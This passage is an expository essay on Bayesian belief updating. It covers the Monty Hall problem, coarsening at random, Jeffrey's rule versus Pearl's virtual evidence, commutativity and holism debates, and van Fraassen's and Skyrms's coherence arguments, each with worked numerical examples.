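The total probability that he opens door 3 is 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/2. Dividing 1/6 and 1/3 by this total gives the last column, so switching doubles the contestant's chance of winning.

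The second answer is right, as an argument like Lewis's can show. A contestant who follows the first calculation will have credence 1/2 in door 1 whichever door the host opens, because the same reasoning applies to door 2. A bookmaker can therefore buy a $1 bet on door 1 from the contestant for 33 cents before the host opens a door, and sell it back for 50 cents afterwards. The contestant has conditionalised, in a sense, but is certain to lose 17 cents. The contestant also violates the martingale condition, that a current credence should equal one's present expectation of one's future credence. The first calculation fails because "a goat is behind door 2" and "a goat is behind door 3" are both true when the car is behind door 1, so they do not form a partition, while "the host opened door 2" and "the host opened door 3" do.

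The answer depends on the host's habits, even though the contestant sees the same door open on the same goat in every case. If the host opens door 3 with probability q when the car is behind door 1, then the probability that the car is behind door 1 after he opens door 3 is q/(1 + q). This is 0 if he avoids door 3 whenever he can (q = 0), and 1/2 if he always opens it when he can (q = 1). If the host had forgotten where the car was and opened door 2 or door 3 at random, a goat behind door 3 would also leave doors 1 and 2 equally likely.

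### Coarsening at random

Statisticians had met the same problem in incomplete data and worked out when the simple calculation gives the right answer. In *Updating Probabilities* (2003), Grünwald and Halpern applied the statisticians' condition to puzzles like Monty Hall. They distinguish a naive space, which contains only the possible states of the world (in Monty Hall, the three positions of the car), from a sophisticated space, which also records what the agent is told. In their model, the agent is always told something true, of the form "the actual state is in the set U". They ask when conditioning on U in the naive space gives the same answer as conditioning on "I was told U" in the sophisticated space.

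It does so exactly when the probability of being told U is the same in every state in U that has positive probability. This condition is called coarsening at random, because the message is a coarser description of the actual state, and the choice of message must not depend on which state in U is the actual one. The reason is a short calculation. For any state w in U,

P(w | told U) = P(told U | w) × P(w) / P(told U).

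If P(told U | w) has the same value a throughout U, then P(told U) is a × P(U). The a's cancel in (a × P(w))/(a × P(U)), leaving the naive answer, P(w)/P(U).

Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is certain to hold, whatever the probabilities, only if no two possible messages overlap. When there are just two messages and they overlap, it cannot hold for both unless the overlap has probability 0 or 1. In the Monty Hall problem, for example, the host must open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, so the condition requires him to open door 3 with probability 1 when the car is behind door 1 as well. He must also open door 2 if the car is behind door 3, so the condition requires him to open door 2 with probability 1 when the car is behind door 1. He cannot do both, so the naive calculation cannot be right for both of the doors he might open, however he chooses between them.

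Naive conditioning can give the correct answer even when the possible messages overlap. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* discusses a prison puzzle with the same arithmetic as Monty Hall. One of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, each with probability 1/3. Art persuades a guard to name a prisoner who will go free, but the guard may not tell Art his own fate. If the guard says "Carl", naive conditioning raises Art's probability of execution from 1/3 to 1/2, as it would if he said "Bob". Suppose instead that the guard picks at random between the two prisoners who will go free, even if one of them is Art. He is equally likely to say "Carl" whether the condemned man is Art or Bob, so coarsening at random holds and 1/2 is correct. Art should be more worried in this version because the guard could have named him and did not.

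An observer can satisfy the condition simply by choosing what to look at without regard to the state of the world and then reporting whatever they see. The forgetful host does this when he picks a door at random. Many scientific instruments probably come close, which helps explain why people can often condition on a reading without thinking about protocols.

In other cases the condition is doubtful and hard to check. Suppose 100 patients start a trial of a blood-pressure drug and 40 drop out before the final measurement. Among the 60 who remain, blood pressure has fallen by 10 points on average. The average effect across all 100 is 10 points if the drug would have worked equally well for the patients who left, but only 6 if it did nothing for them. Grünwald and Halpern cite a real trial in which doctors judged that the effect on those who dropped out was very different. They also report a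 theorem of Gill, van der Laan and Robins (1997) that incomplete data of this kind can never by themselves refute the assumption of coarsening at random, so support for it has to come from knowledge of how the data went missing.

Jeffrey's rule has the same problem. Grünwald and Halpern show that it agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space only if, within each cell of the partition, the agent is equally likely to receive the uncertain evidence in every state. In the example of the cloth seen by candlelight, if the shopkeeper tends to use candlelight for cloths he has had trouble selling, then being shown this one makes a sale less likely whatever its colour. Jeffrey's rule will then give too high a probability of a sale, even if the new credences in green, blue and violet are right.

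### The cost of a richer event space

The standard Bayesian reply to all these puzzles is that a person should condition on everything they have learned, including the fact that they learned it. "I was told U" and "I was told V" cannot both describe the only message received, so messages described in this way never overlap, and conditioning on them is always safe. *Robust Probability Updating* says the fault lies "not with conditioning, but with conditioning within the wrong sample space".

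This diagnosis is correct. None of the puzzles is a counterexample to conditionalisation once the event space includes the messages and the agent has credences about them. Shafer agrees, but argues that to condition on having learned something, a person needs a probability model of their whole learning process, so the reply already assumes a protocol. He thinks leaving this assumption unstated is deceptive, because anyone who states it will see that they often cannot satisfy it.

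The collector from the first example shows what satisfying it would involve. The painting passed a pigment test, which took the odds that it was genuine from 3:1 to 6:1. Suppose the news came from the dealer, who would have had the painting tested up to three times and reported the first pass. If the results are independent given whether the painting is genuine, then a genuine painting passes at least once with probability 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936, and a forgery with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657. The likelihood ratio drops from 2 to about 1.42, and the collector's credence should be about 0.81 instead of 0.857. If the dealer was prepared to pay for ten tests, it should be about 0.755, barely above the initial 0.75. Even if the dealer ran only one test, the right credence depends on what the dealer would have done after a failure, and the collector may know nothing about that.

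Using a richer space raises problems besides missing probabilities. Grünwald and Halpern point out that people often don't know which messages were possible, and may see the need for a richer space only after hearing something unexpected. The space can also be very large. A computer tracking which of 100 people have a disease already has 2¹⁰⁰ states, about 10³⁰, before it considers what anyone might have reported in each.

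Sometimes a person can decide without the missing probabilities. In the Monty Hall problem, the probability that the prize is behind door 1, q/(1 + q), is never more than 1/2, so switching is at least as good as staying whatever q is. Someone who had to name a price for a bet on door 1 would still need to know q. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) develops update rules for problems in which the agent does not know how the message was chosen.

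Shafer allows that conditioning can be persuasive without a protocol, provided that nothing has systematically biased the choice of information. He also observes that in everyday problems the analyst decides which evidence to treat as old and use for the prior, and which to treat as new and condition on. The analyst often looks for the "old" evidence only after obtaining the "new". Shafer would like to define the absence of bias more exactly, but the only obvious way is to specify a random process that selects the information, and that would be a protocol.

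Conditionalisation thus works in the richer event space, but it needs more input, as it did in the sensory reply to Jeffrey's cloth example. A collector can conditionalise on the dealer's report if she had already thought about the dealer's habits. If she thinks about them only after the telephone call, she must first form opinions about them, and conditionalisation cannot supply those opinions because they were not among her old credences.

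## 1978 to 2026: rules for turning experience into a change of probability

Jeffrey's rule does not require the likelihoods that conditionalisation needs, but it takes new credences as its input. As Carnap pointed out, these reflect both the latest experience and everything the person believed before. Since the late 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a rule that takes the old credence and the contribution of the experience as separate inputs.

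*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* calls this the "input problem" and quickly sets aside the simplest proposal, which Carnap's point already rules out. On that proposal, each kind of experience comes with fixed new credences, such as 0.70 for green after a particular look by candlelight.

### Field's formula and Garber's ten glances

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a better answer in *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978). On his account an experience has a fixed strength, a number α, which is the same whatever the person believed beforehand. For a proposition A and its negation, the new credence is

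q(A) = eᵅp(A) / (eᵅp(A) + e⁻ᵅp(not-A)).

The formula is simpler in odds. Dividing the new credence in A by the new credence in not-A gives

new odds = e²ᵅ × old odds.

An experience of strength zero changes nothing, a positive strength favours A, and a negative one counts against it. If the strength α is about 0.2, the experience multiplies the odds of A by 1.5, which takes one person from 0.5 to 0.6 and another from 0.1 to about 0.14. Their credences still differ, but the experience has multiplied both people's odds by the same factor, and this shared effect is what Carnap wanted a rule to capture. Jeffrey's rule then carries the change in the probability of A through to each person's other beliefs.

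Field thought the strength depended on the physical stimulation of the senses. Daniel Garber replied in *Field and Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1980) that a person can have the same stimulation many times. Suppose someone glances at a cloth in poor light, and the glance favours green over blue by 3:2. They look again from the same spot, and the cloth looks exactly the same. Field's formula multiplies the odds by 1.5 for each glance, so the credence in green rises from 0.5 to 0.6, then to 0.69 and 0.77. After ten glances the odds are 1.5¹⁰, about 58:1, and the credence is about 0.98, even though the person has seen nothing new since the first glance.

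Garber's example refutes the claim that strength depends only on the stimulus, but multiplication still works. A person who remembers the first glance would expect the second to look the same whether the cloth was green or blue, so the likelihood ratio of the second glance is about 1:1. Multiplying the odds by 1 nine times leaves the credence at 0.6. However, the strength of a glance now depends on what the person has already seen, so nobody can determine it from the experience alone.

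### Order-dependence and virtual evidence

Field's formula handles several experiences better than Jeffrey's rule does. Suppose Ann and Ben are a couple who usually go to parties together. A friend arriving at a party gives credence 0.4 to both of them being there, 0.4 to neither, and 0.1 to each being there alone. The friend glimpses someone across the room who might be Ben, and then someone who might be Ann.

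If the first glimpse raises the credence that Ben is present from 0.5 to 0.6, Jeffrey's rule multiplies the probabilities of the two possibilities that include Ben by 0.6/0.5 and those of the other two by 0.4/0.5. Because the couple usually go together, the credence that Ann is present also rises, to 0.56. The second glimpse then raises it to 0.6. The table shows the result of setting the two credences in this order and in the reverse order.

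| Possibility | Start | Jeffrey's rule, Ben first | Jeffrey's rule, Ann first | Virtual evidence, either order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.400 | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.562 |
| Ann alone | 0.100 | 0.086 | 0.109 | 0.094 |
| Ben alone | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Neither | 0.400 | 0.291 | 0.291 | 0.250 |
| Credence that Ann is present | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.656 |
| Credence that Ben is present | 0.500 | 0.623 | 0.600 | 0.656 |

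Under Jeffrey's rule, whichever credence the friend sets last ends at 0.6, while the other rises to 0.623. The starting credences treat Ann and Ben alike, so only the order can explain the difference. The effect is stronger when both glimpses are of the same person. Setting the credence that Ann is present to 0.7 and then to 0.6 leaves it at 0.6, so the earlier glimpse has no effect on the final value.

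The last column uses virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). Virtual evidence is an update specified only by a likelihood ratio; no event in the agent's event space represents what was observed. Each glimpse has a ratio of 3:2 in favour of the person's presence. The friend multiplies "both present" by 3 × 3, each of the mixed possibilities by 3 × 2 and "neither" by 2 × 2. This gives 3.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.6, which the friend then divides by their total, 6.4. The order of the glimpses doesn't affect the result because the numbers can be multiplied in any order.

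Pearl's arithmetic is the same as Field's, with the likelihood ratio in place of e²ᵅ. His version needs no theory of sensory stimulation, since the ratio can be anyone's judgment of how strongly something supports a proposition. This makes it convenient for combining the opinions of experts who cannot fully explain their judgments. Suppose a collector's odds that a painting is genuine are 3:1. A conservator reports that what she saw under the microscope is three times as likely in a genuine painting as in a forgery. An art historian thinks the brushwork is half as likely in a genuine one. The collector multiplies 3 by 3 and by ½ to get odds of 9:2, a credence of about 0.82. If the conservator had reported her own credence instead, the collector would have had to work out what she believed before she used the microscope. But if both experts had relied on the same X-ray, multiplying their ratios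 would have counted it twice, just as Field's formula counts Garber's glance ten times.

### When updates commute

Two updates commute if they give the same result in either order. Jeffrey updates sometimes commute even without Pearl's method. If Ann's and Ben's attendance had been independent, changing one credence would have left the other unchanged, and both would have ended at 0.6 in either order. Wagner's *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity* (2002) gives a more general condition in terms of the Bayes factor, the number by which an update multiplies the odds between two cells of a partition. Jeffrey updates commute if each experience keeps the same Bayes factors when the order changes. The converse also holds, apart from some special cases.

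The party example breaks this condition. When the friend sets Ben's credence first, moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a Bayes factor of 3:2. This raises Ann's credence to 0.56, and moving it from there to 0.6 requires a factor of 33:28, or about 1.18. In the reverse order, Ann's glimpse has a factor of 3:2 and Ben's has 33:28. Wagner concludes that the worry about order has caused "much unjustified concern", because equal posterior credences are not a good test of having learned the same thing.

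*Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?* (Lange 2000) defends the rule in a similar way, by asking when two sensory experiences are the same. A glimpse that moves someone from 0.5 to 0.6 is stronger evidence than one that moves them from 0.56 to 0.6. The two middle columns of the table therefore describe two different pairs of glimpses, not the same pair in opposite orders, so we shouldn't expect them to lead to the same beliefs.

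This is a good defence of the rule as a description of changes that have already happened, but it offers little to someone programming a computer to combine reports as they come in, because a list of target credences does not determine what each report contributed. The problem still comes up in physics, where *Quantum Belief Characterization* (Liu, Sekatski and Scarani, 2026) traces the order-dependence of Jeffrey's rule to the fact that uncertain evidence has meaning only relative to the agent's current beliefs.

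### What does "80 per cent sure" mean?

The choice between the two rules can matter a great deal in practice. The computer scientist Bart Jacobs gives a medical example in *Pearl's & Jeffrey's update rules in probabilistic learning* (2025). A disease affects 10% of people, and a test for it is positive for 90% of those who have it and 5% of those who do not. A doctor reads a patient's test in bad light and is only 80% sure that it is positive. The probability that the patient has the disease is then 54% by Jeffrey's rule and 26% by Pearl's.

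To get the higher figure, the doctor works out the probability of disease given a definite positive, which is about 0.667, and given a definite negative, which is about 0.012. Jeffrey's rule averages them with weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 × 0.667 + 0.2 × 0.012 = 0.54.

Pearl's rule uses 80:20 as a likelihood ratio for the reading. The reading has weight 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the patient is sick and 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.23 if the patient is healthy. Multiplying these weights by the prior probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.074 and 0.207, so the probability of disease is 0.074/(0.074 + 0.207), or 26%.

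Jacobs asks whether the doctor should use Jeffrey's rule or Pearl's, and remarks that the literature does not distinguish the two well. The answer seems to depend on what the doctor means by 80%, so a report of "80%" alone is not enough to do the calculation. Before looking, the doctor gave a positive result a probability of only 0.135. If 80% is the doctor's considered credence after allowing for that, then Jeffrey's rule is correct, and the look must have multiplied the odds of a positive result by about 26. If the doctor means that readings in this light are right four times out of five, then Pearl's rule is correct. The look multiplied the odds by 4, and the credence that the test is positive is only about 38%.

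Jacobs also explains that Pearl's rule increases the probability the beliefs give to the evidence, while Jeffrey's rule reduces the mismatch between the observed distribution and the one the beliefs predict. In this case, Pearl's rule raises the probability of the evidence from 0.28 to 0.36. Jeffrey's rule raises the predicted chance of a positive result from 0.135 to about 0.5, closer to the target of 0.8.

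For a patient with two positive tests and one negative, Jacobs calculates a 79% probability of disease using Pearl's rule and less than 50% using Jeffrey's. Ordinary conditionalisation also gives 79% if the tests are independent given the patient's condition. Jeffrey's rule is a poor choice here because the patient has three definite results, not one uncertain result with a two-thirds probability of being positive.

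### The coloured light

Both rules hold fixed the probabilities conditional on each cell of the partition. David Christensen argued in *Confirmational Holism and Bayesian Epistemology* (1992) that this is a problem when the force of an experience depends on background beliefs, and Jonathan Weisberg developed the problem into a dilemma in *Commutativity or Holism?* (2009).

*How to learn from theory-dependent evidence; or commutativity and holism* (Gallow 2014) gives an example. Sabeen is about to look at a cube that is either red or green, and gives each colour a credence of 0.5. She is 90% confident that the lighting is normal. Otherwise it is trick lighting, which can make a cube of either colour look red or green. She thinks the lighting is unrelated to the cube's actual colour. The cube looks red, and her credence that it is red rises to 0.95. Then she looks up and sees a trick light.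 Her credence in red should go back to 0.5, because she no longer has any reason to trust what she saw.

A Jeffrey update on the cube's colour cannot produce this result. Before the look, Sabeen's credence in trick lighting was 0.1 given that the cube was red and 0.1 given that it was green. Rigidity keeps both figures at 0.1 after the look. By the ratio formula, her new credence that the cube is red, given trick lighting, is then

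(0.1 × 0.95) / 0.1 = 0.95.

When she discovers the trick light, her credence in red stays at 0.95, because the lighting and the colour were independent before she looked and a rigid update keeps them independent afterwards.

Confirmational holism is the view that the force of an experience depends on background beliefs. Weisberg's dilemma adds the requirement that the order of experiences should not matter. To meet this requirement, one can follow Field and Wagner and give the cube's red look a fixed Bayes factor, here 19:1. But then a person who already knew about the trick light would also go from 0.5 to 0.95 on seeing the cube look red, which is absurd. One can instead let the factor depend on what the person believes about the lighting, so that it is 1:1 for someone who knows about the trick light. Then a person who sees the lamp before the cube ends at 0.5, while one who sees the cube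 first ends at 0.95. Lange might say that seeing a cube under a distrusted light is a different experience from seeing it under a trusted one. Even so, the person who saw the cube first cannot return to 0.5.

### Replies to the dilemma

The natural reply is that Sabeen should have updated on how the cube appeared. Suppose the trick light is equally likely to make the cube look red or green, whatever its real colour. The probability that the cube appears red is then 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50, of which red cubes account for 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. Conditionalising on the appearance raises the credence in red to 0.95 and leaves the credence in trick lighting at 0.1. When Sabeen then learns that the trick light was on, the credence in red drops to 0.5, so ordinary conditionalisation handles the case correctly.

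Gallow accepts the calculation but thinks it only moves the problem. Suppose Sabeen learns that someone has given her a drug that makes people misjudge how things appear to them. If she thought beforehand that the drug was unrelated to how the cube would appear, conditionalising on "the cube appears red" leaves her unable to respond to this news. She could retreat again, to the proposition that the cube appears to appear red, but a holist will find a reason to doubt that too. C. I. Lewis would have said that this regress ends in the given, and Gallow does not try to prove that every belief about appearances is open to doubt. The argument shows only that if every belief one gets directly from experience is open to later doubt, rigid updating on such beliefs is wrong.

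A different reply is that Weisberg chose the wrong partition. Wagner (2011), in *Is conditioning really incompatible with holism?*, argues that rigidity plainly fails for the cube's colour, so Jeffrey's rule never applied to it, and that on an appropriate partition later doubts have the effect they should. Huber (2014), in *For True Conditionalizers Weisberg's Paradox is a False Alarm*, likewise denies that such cases threaten the rule. For Sabeen, the four combinations of colour and lighting will do:

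| Possibility | Before the look | After the look | After seeing the trick light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, normal light | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Green, normal light | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, trick light | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Green, trick light | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

This defends Jeffrey's rule as Jeffrey understood it, since he claimed only that it is correct where rigidity holds. But these four possibilities are the most fine-grained in the example, so the rule only returns the credences Sabeen puts in. Sabeen must already know that the look should leave the two trick-light rows unchanged.

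She also cannot get there by conditionalising on "if the light is normal, the cube is red". Gallow thinks Wagner's discussion points towards this option and shows that it fails. Learning this conditional rules out only the second row, so her credence in normal lighting falls from 0.9 to 9/11, about 0.82. If the cube had looked green, she would have ruled out the first row instead, and her credence would have fallen by the same amount. A bookmaker could therefore sell her a $110 bet on normal lighting for $99 before the look and buy it back for $90 afterwards, whichever colour she saw. Sabeen has made the contestant's mistake in the Monty Hall problem, because the two conditionals she might learn overlap, both being true when the light is a trick.

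Gallow's own rule starts from a different kind of input. An experience supplies pairs, each consisting of a background theory tᵢ and the evidence eᵢ that the person has if that theory is true. The theories form a partition. The person conditionalises separately within each theory and keeps the credences in the theories fixed:

q(H) = p(H|t₁ and e₁)p(t₁) + … + p(H|tₙ and eₙ)p(tₙ).

If the lighting is normal, Sabeen's evidence is that the cube is red, but if it is trick lighting, she has no evidence. Her credence in red becomes 1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. Her credence in red given trick lighting is still 0.5, so her overall credence returns to 0.5 when she sees the lamp. The rule treats the drug as another background theory. When the evidence is the same under every theory, the rule reduces to conditionalisation.

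This simple form of the rule has two defects, and Gallow repairs both. The first is that experience never changes the credences in the background theories. If the trick light makes a cube look red twice as often as not, a red-looking cube should make Sabeen a little more suspicious of the light. The repaired rule raises or lowers the credence in each theory according to how well that theory predicted the evidence common to all the theories. The cube appears red under both lighting theories, so Sabeen's credence in trick lighting rises from 0.10 to about 0.13. The second defect is that the result depends on the order of the experiences. To remove that dependence, Gallow has the person keep their initial credences and a complete record of the pairs, then recalculate from the beginning each time with all the pairs combined.

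This resolves the dilemma, but it requires the person to remember every past input, whereas someone who conditionalises can discard the evidence after each update. Gallow also remains neutral on which pairs a given experience provides, so the rule specifies how Sabeen should update once she knows what she would have learned under each kind of lighting, but not how she knows it.

### Yablo's rule

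Yablo's objection to rigidity comes from a different direction. In his example of the three coins, the news that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads made three heads more likely when the person saw a coin land than when a sign announced it. Yablo proposes a rule, active conditioning, that covers both cases. It uses a partition of what the observation might have shown. If O₁, …, Oₙ are the possibilities for everything relevant that the observation showed, the rule is

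q(H) = q(O₁)p(H|O₁) + … + q(Oₙ)p(H|Oₙ).

Suppose the person sees a coin lying heads up, the curtain closes, and when it opens again they see a coin lying heads up in the same place. It may or may not be the same coin. From the look of the coins and the time between the sightings, the person gives credence 1/2 to having seen both coins, 1/4 to having seen only Al's and 1/4 to having seen only Betty's. If they saw both, three heads has probability 1/2, because only Cleo's coin is in doubt. If they saw just one, it has probability 1/4. The rule gives

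1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/8.

Conditionalising on "Al's coin or Betty's landed heads" would still give 1/6. The probability that both of those coins landed heads, given that at least one did, was 1/3 before the sightings and is 3/4 after them, so the update is not rigid with respect to the proposition learned.

Yablo assigns the new credences to what the person saw and not directly to how the coins landed, because the person has to work out the credences about the coins from the experience. When the person sees one unidentified coin land heads, the probability that Al's coin landed heads is 3/4, but nothing in the experience looks 3/4 probable. The person can tell that there is an even chance that the coin in view is Al's. To get 3/4, they have to add the chance that it is Betty's and that Al's landed heads out of sight, which is 1/2 × 1/2. Jeffrey's rule, applied to the coins,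 would require the 3/4 as an input, so the person would have to do much of the updating before using the rule.

However, the formula has the same form as Jeffrey's rule and is rigid with respect to what the observation showed. If someone later came to doubt their ability to tell coins apart, Weisberg's problem could arise again at that level. Yablo also acknowledges that no algorithm will settle how seriously to take each possibility.

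More controversially, the rule implies that logically equivalent statements can be different evidence. Suppose a doctor tells a patient that an ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is logically equivalent to saying that it is sprained. If a break was 50% likely and unrelated to a sprain, conditionalising on the statement leaves the probability of a break at 50%. Yablo's rule raises it to 75% if the examination was equally likely to have revealed just a sprain or both injuries.

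The patient would surely be right to worry. But a defender of conditionalisation can explain the worry by the doctor's choice of words, since doctors rarely mention a break for no reason. This explanation requires the event space to include the doctor's remark, and the patient to have opinions about when doctors say such things. Yablo allows that this is possible but finds it retrograde. The disagreement is over whether the patient had those opinions before the remark or formed them on hearing it, and 75% is compatible with either.

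### Representing a change and computing it

Showing that a change of mind fits one of these rules does little to defend it, because almost any change can be made to fit. Suppose the friend at the party falls asleep on the sofa and wakes with credences of 0.1 that Ann and Ben are both there, 0.2 that only Ann is, 0.3 that only Ben is and 0.4 that neither is. Dividing these by the original 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 gives 0.25, 2, 3 and 1. Virtual evidence with likelihoods in the ratio 1:8:12:4 produces this change, and so does a Jeffrey update on the four possibilities. The same construction works for any change over finitely many possibilities that does not raise a credence from zero.

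Every such update, even one caused by a dream or a blow to the head, is therefore Bayesian with suitable virtual evidence. Abram Demski, who researches theories of rational agency, makes the same observation about what he calls fluid updates, which are belief changes that do not satisfy rigidity. They are not rigid with respect to any coarse partition a person would naturally use, but they are Jeffrey updates on a fine enough partition. Being able to represent a belief change this way therefore does not justify it.

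In 2020 Demski discussed virtual evidence with readers of an online forum, one of whom asked why the message carrying the evidence could not be treated as an ordinary event. Suppose a neighbour telephones to say that a burglar alarm is ringing. Pearl would have the homeowner apply a likelihood ratio, say 4:1, to the proposition that the alarm is ringing. The reader proposed conditionalising on the call itself. Suppose the neighbour would call with probability 0.8 when the alarm rings and 0.2 when it does not, and the alarm rings in 95% of burglaries and 1% of the time otherwise. The probability of a call is then 0.77 given a burglary and about 0.21 given none, so a burglary that was 1% likely becomes about 3.6% likely. Virtual evidence of 4:1 gives the same answer but requires only the ratio of 0.8 to 0.2, while the reader's method requires both probabilities.

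Demski agreed that one can always add an event to stand for the message, even an event defined as "an update with these likelihood ratios occurred". But the person first works out how much to change their beliefs by some other means, then chooses the event's likelihoods to match. The result satisfies Bayes' rule, but the rule isn't used to compute the update. Demski was thinking mainly of logical induction, a method of reasoning about mathematics in which new beliefs are the balance point of a simulated market.

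The reader was right about the telephone, because a homeowner who knows the neighbour can estimate both likelihoods before it rings and then use conditionalisation to work out how far to change a credence. But a mathematician who becomes more confident of a conjecture after an afternoon's thought usually has no such estimates beforehand, and can assign likelihoods to the afternoon only by looking at how far the credence moved.

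## 1980 to 2017: coherent belief change without a rule for evidence

Almost any single change of belief is a Bayesian update on suitable virtual evidence, so one change seldom shows whether a person was reasonable. From about 1980, philosophers and statisticians looked instead at people's current opinions about what they will believe later. Bas van Fraassen's *Rational Belief and Probability Kinematics* (1980) divided a theory of rational belief into the person's present state of opinion, a commitment that governs how it may change, and the inputs that experience may deliver. This division lets a critic fault someone's commitment without knowing anything about the inputs.

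### Van Fraassen's forecaster

In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) imagines a forecaster called Piero. At 6 p.m. Piero announces a probability of rain, and he revises it for the 8 a.m. news using overnight data and the procedures in a training manual he wrote. One evening he announces 50%. A colleague works through the manual and finds that every possible set of overnight data leads to a morning forecast below 20%.

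The colleague can tell that something is wrong with Piero's forecasting without knowing what the data will be or whether it will rain. Van Fraassen's General Reflection Principle excludes such cases by requiring a person's current opinion about an event to lie within the range of opinions they think they may have about it later.

The principle had a sharper form in his earlier paper *Belief and the Will* (1984), for people with exact credences. If P is a person's present credence function and pₜ the one they will have at a later time t, then

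P(A | pₜ(A) = x) = x.

This is Reflection. On the supposition that she will be 70% confident of rain tomorrow morning, a person who satisfies it is 70% confident of rain now. It follows that her present credence is the average of the credences she might have tomorrow, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is, and this is the martingale condition. The statistician Michael Goldstein had given essentially the same argument for an equivalent principle in *The Prevision of a Prevision* (1983), as van Fraassen later acknowledged. ("Prevision" is de Finetti's word for an expected value.)

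Anyone who plans to conditionalise on one cell of a partition satisfies Reflection, because P(A) is a weighted average of the probabilities P(A|Eᵢ). But a person can also satisfy Reflection without having any list of possible evidence, which is why van Fraassen valued the principle. He didn't think rationality required a policy of conditionalising, and he offered Reflection as a partial answer to the question "if not Conditionalization, then what?"

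Jeffrey's mature view, set out in the essays of *Probability and the Art of Judgment* (1992), is broadly similar. According to *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning*, he denied that inquiry has an ideal, unbiased starting point. When rigidity fails, people may change their minds without following a rule, but their expectations about their later credences must still fit their current ones.

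### A proof with two tickets

The usual proof of the martingale condition is a Dutch book argument. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that train drivers will strike next month. The agent also thinks this credence is equally likely to be 0.7 or 0.3 tomorrow, so the expected value of tomorrow's credence is 0.5.

A bookmaker sells the agent a bet for 60 cents that pays $1 if there is a strike. The bookmaker also buys a certificate from the agent that will pay 1 cent for each percentage point of the agent's credence in the strike tomorrow, so a credence of 0.7 would pay 70 cents. The agent expects to pay out 50 cents, so it accepts 50 cents for the certificate. Tomorrow the bookmaker collects on the certificate and buys back the bet at the agent's new price.

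| Agent's gain or loss, in cents | Tomorrow's credence is 0.7 | Tomorrow's credence is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Buys the bet today | −60 | −60 |
| Sells the certificate today | +50 | +50 |
| Pays out on the certificate | −70 | −30 |
| Sells the bet back | +70 | +30 |
| Total | −10 | −10 |

The last two payments cancel out regardless of tomorrow's credence, so the agent loses the 10-cent gap between present credence and expected credence. If the expected credence were higher, the bookmaker would reverse every trade.

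This bookmaker needs only the agent's opinions today, including those about tomorrow's credence, whereas the bookmaker in Lewis's argument for conditionalisation also needs an updating plan and a list of what the agent might learn. A radical probabilist who has no idea what might change their mind can still be exploited in this way, but can avoid it just by matching today's credence to the credence they expect to have tomorrow.

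The proof assumes that the same number sets both the certificate's payment and the price at which the agent sells the bet. If the certificate pays according to the agent's report, and the agent reports 0.3 but trades as though the credence were 0.45, the agent ends up 5 cents ahead. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) objects to assumptions of infallibility in arguments of this kind. It argues that without them, a coherent agent who conditionalises but violates Reflection faces no sure loss, whereas an agent who follows some other updating rule still does. If that is right, the betting argument for Reflection is weaker than the one for conditionalisation.

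Reflection is also stronger than the martingale condition. Suppose the agent has credence 0.5 in the strike and will toss a coin, moving to 0.7 if it lands heads and 0.3 if it lands tails. The expected credence is 0.5, as the martingale condition requires. But the agent knows the coin is unrelated to the strike, so their probability of a strike, conditional on tomorrow's credence being 0.7, is still 0.5 rather than the 0.7 that Reflection requires. A conditional bet and a side bet like Lewis's will cost this agent 10 cents however the coin lands.

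### Skyrms's market

The philosopher Brian Skyrms (2006) begins *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism* with an example that involves no probabilities, a market in apples and oranges. Today an apple costs $1 and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple will cost either $1 or $2. A trader can collect $3 today by promising to deliver one orange tomorrow, then buy two apples and keep the remaining dollar. Tomorrow an apple will be worth at least as much as an orange, so the trader can exchange one apple for the orange owed. Economists call this riskless profit arbitrage.

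The prices of several goods leave no room for arbitrage exactly when today's list of prices is a sum of positive multiples of tomorrow's possible lists. Skyrms applies this result to tickets that each pay $1 if a given proposition is true, and treats their prices as degrees of belief.

Reflection follows from the prices of two such tickets. One pays $1 if tomorrow's credence in a strike is 0.7. The other pays $1 if tomorrow's credence is 0.7 and there is a strike. If tomorrow's credence is 0.7, the first ticket will be worth $1 and the second 70 cents. Otherwise, both will be worthless. The second ticket will be worth seven tenths of the first either way, so unless it costs seven tenths as much today, someone can make a riskless profit. The ratio of the two prices is today's conditional probability of a strike, given that tomorrow's credence will be 0.7, so that probability must also be 0.7.

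Skyrms never says what might move the credence. There may be propositions whose truth would produce each of tomorrow's possible credences, but the argument does not need them. It does require that the truth eventually comes out and the parties settle every bet, perhaps, as Skyrms suggests, on Judgment Day. Conditionalisation also returns in an odd form, because an agent who satisfies Reflection changes belief as though by conditioning on a proposition about their own new credences. Skyrms remarks that this is very different from the reports of experience that C. I. Lewis had in mind.

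The same approach supports Jeffrey's rule in some circumstances, as Skyrms had argued in *Dynamic Coherence and Probability Kinematics* (1987). Suppose a commuter gives a late train probability 0.9 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. In two days she will learn whether the bridge is closed and nothing else, so her credence in a late train will then be 0.9 or 0.2. Tomorrow she hears a rumour that leaves her 70% confident that the bridge is closed. To satisfy the martingale condition tomorrow, her credence in a late train must be

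0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

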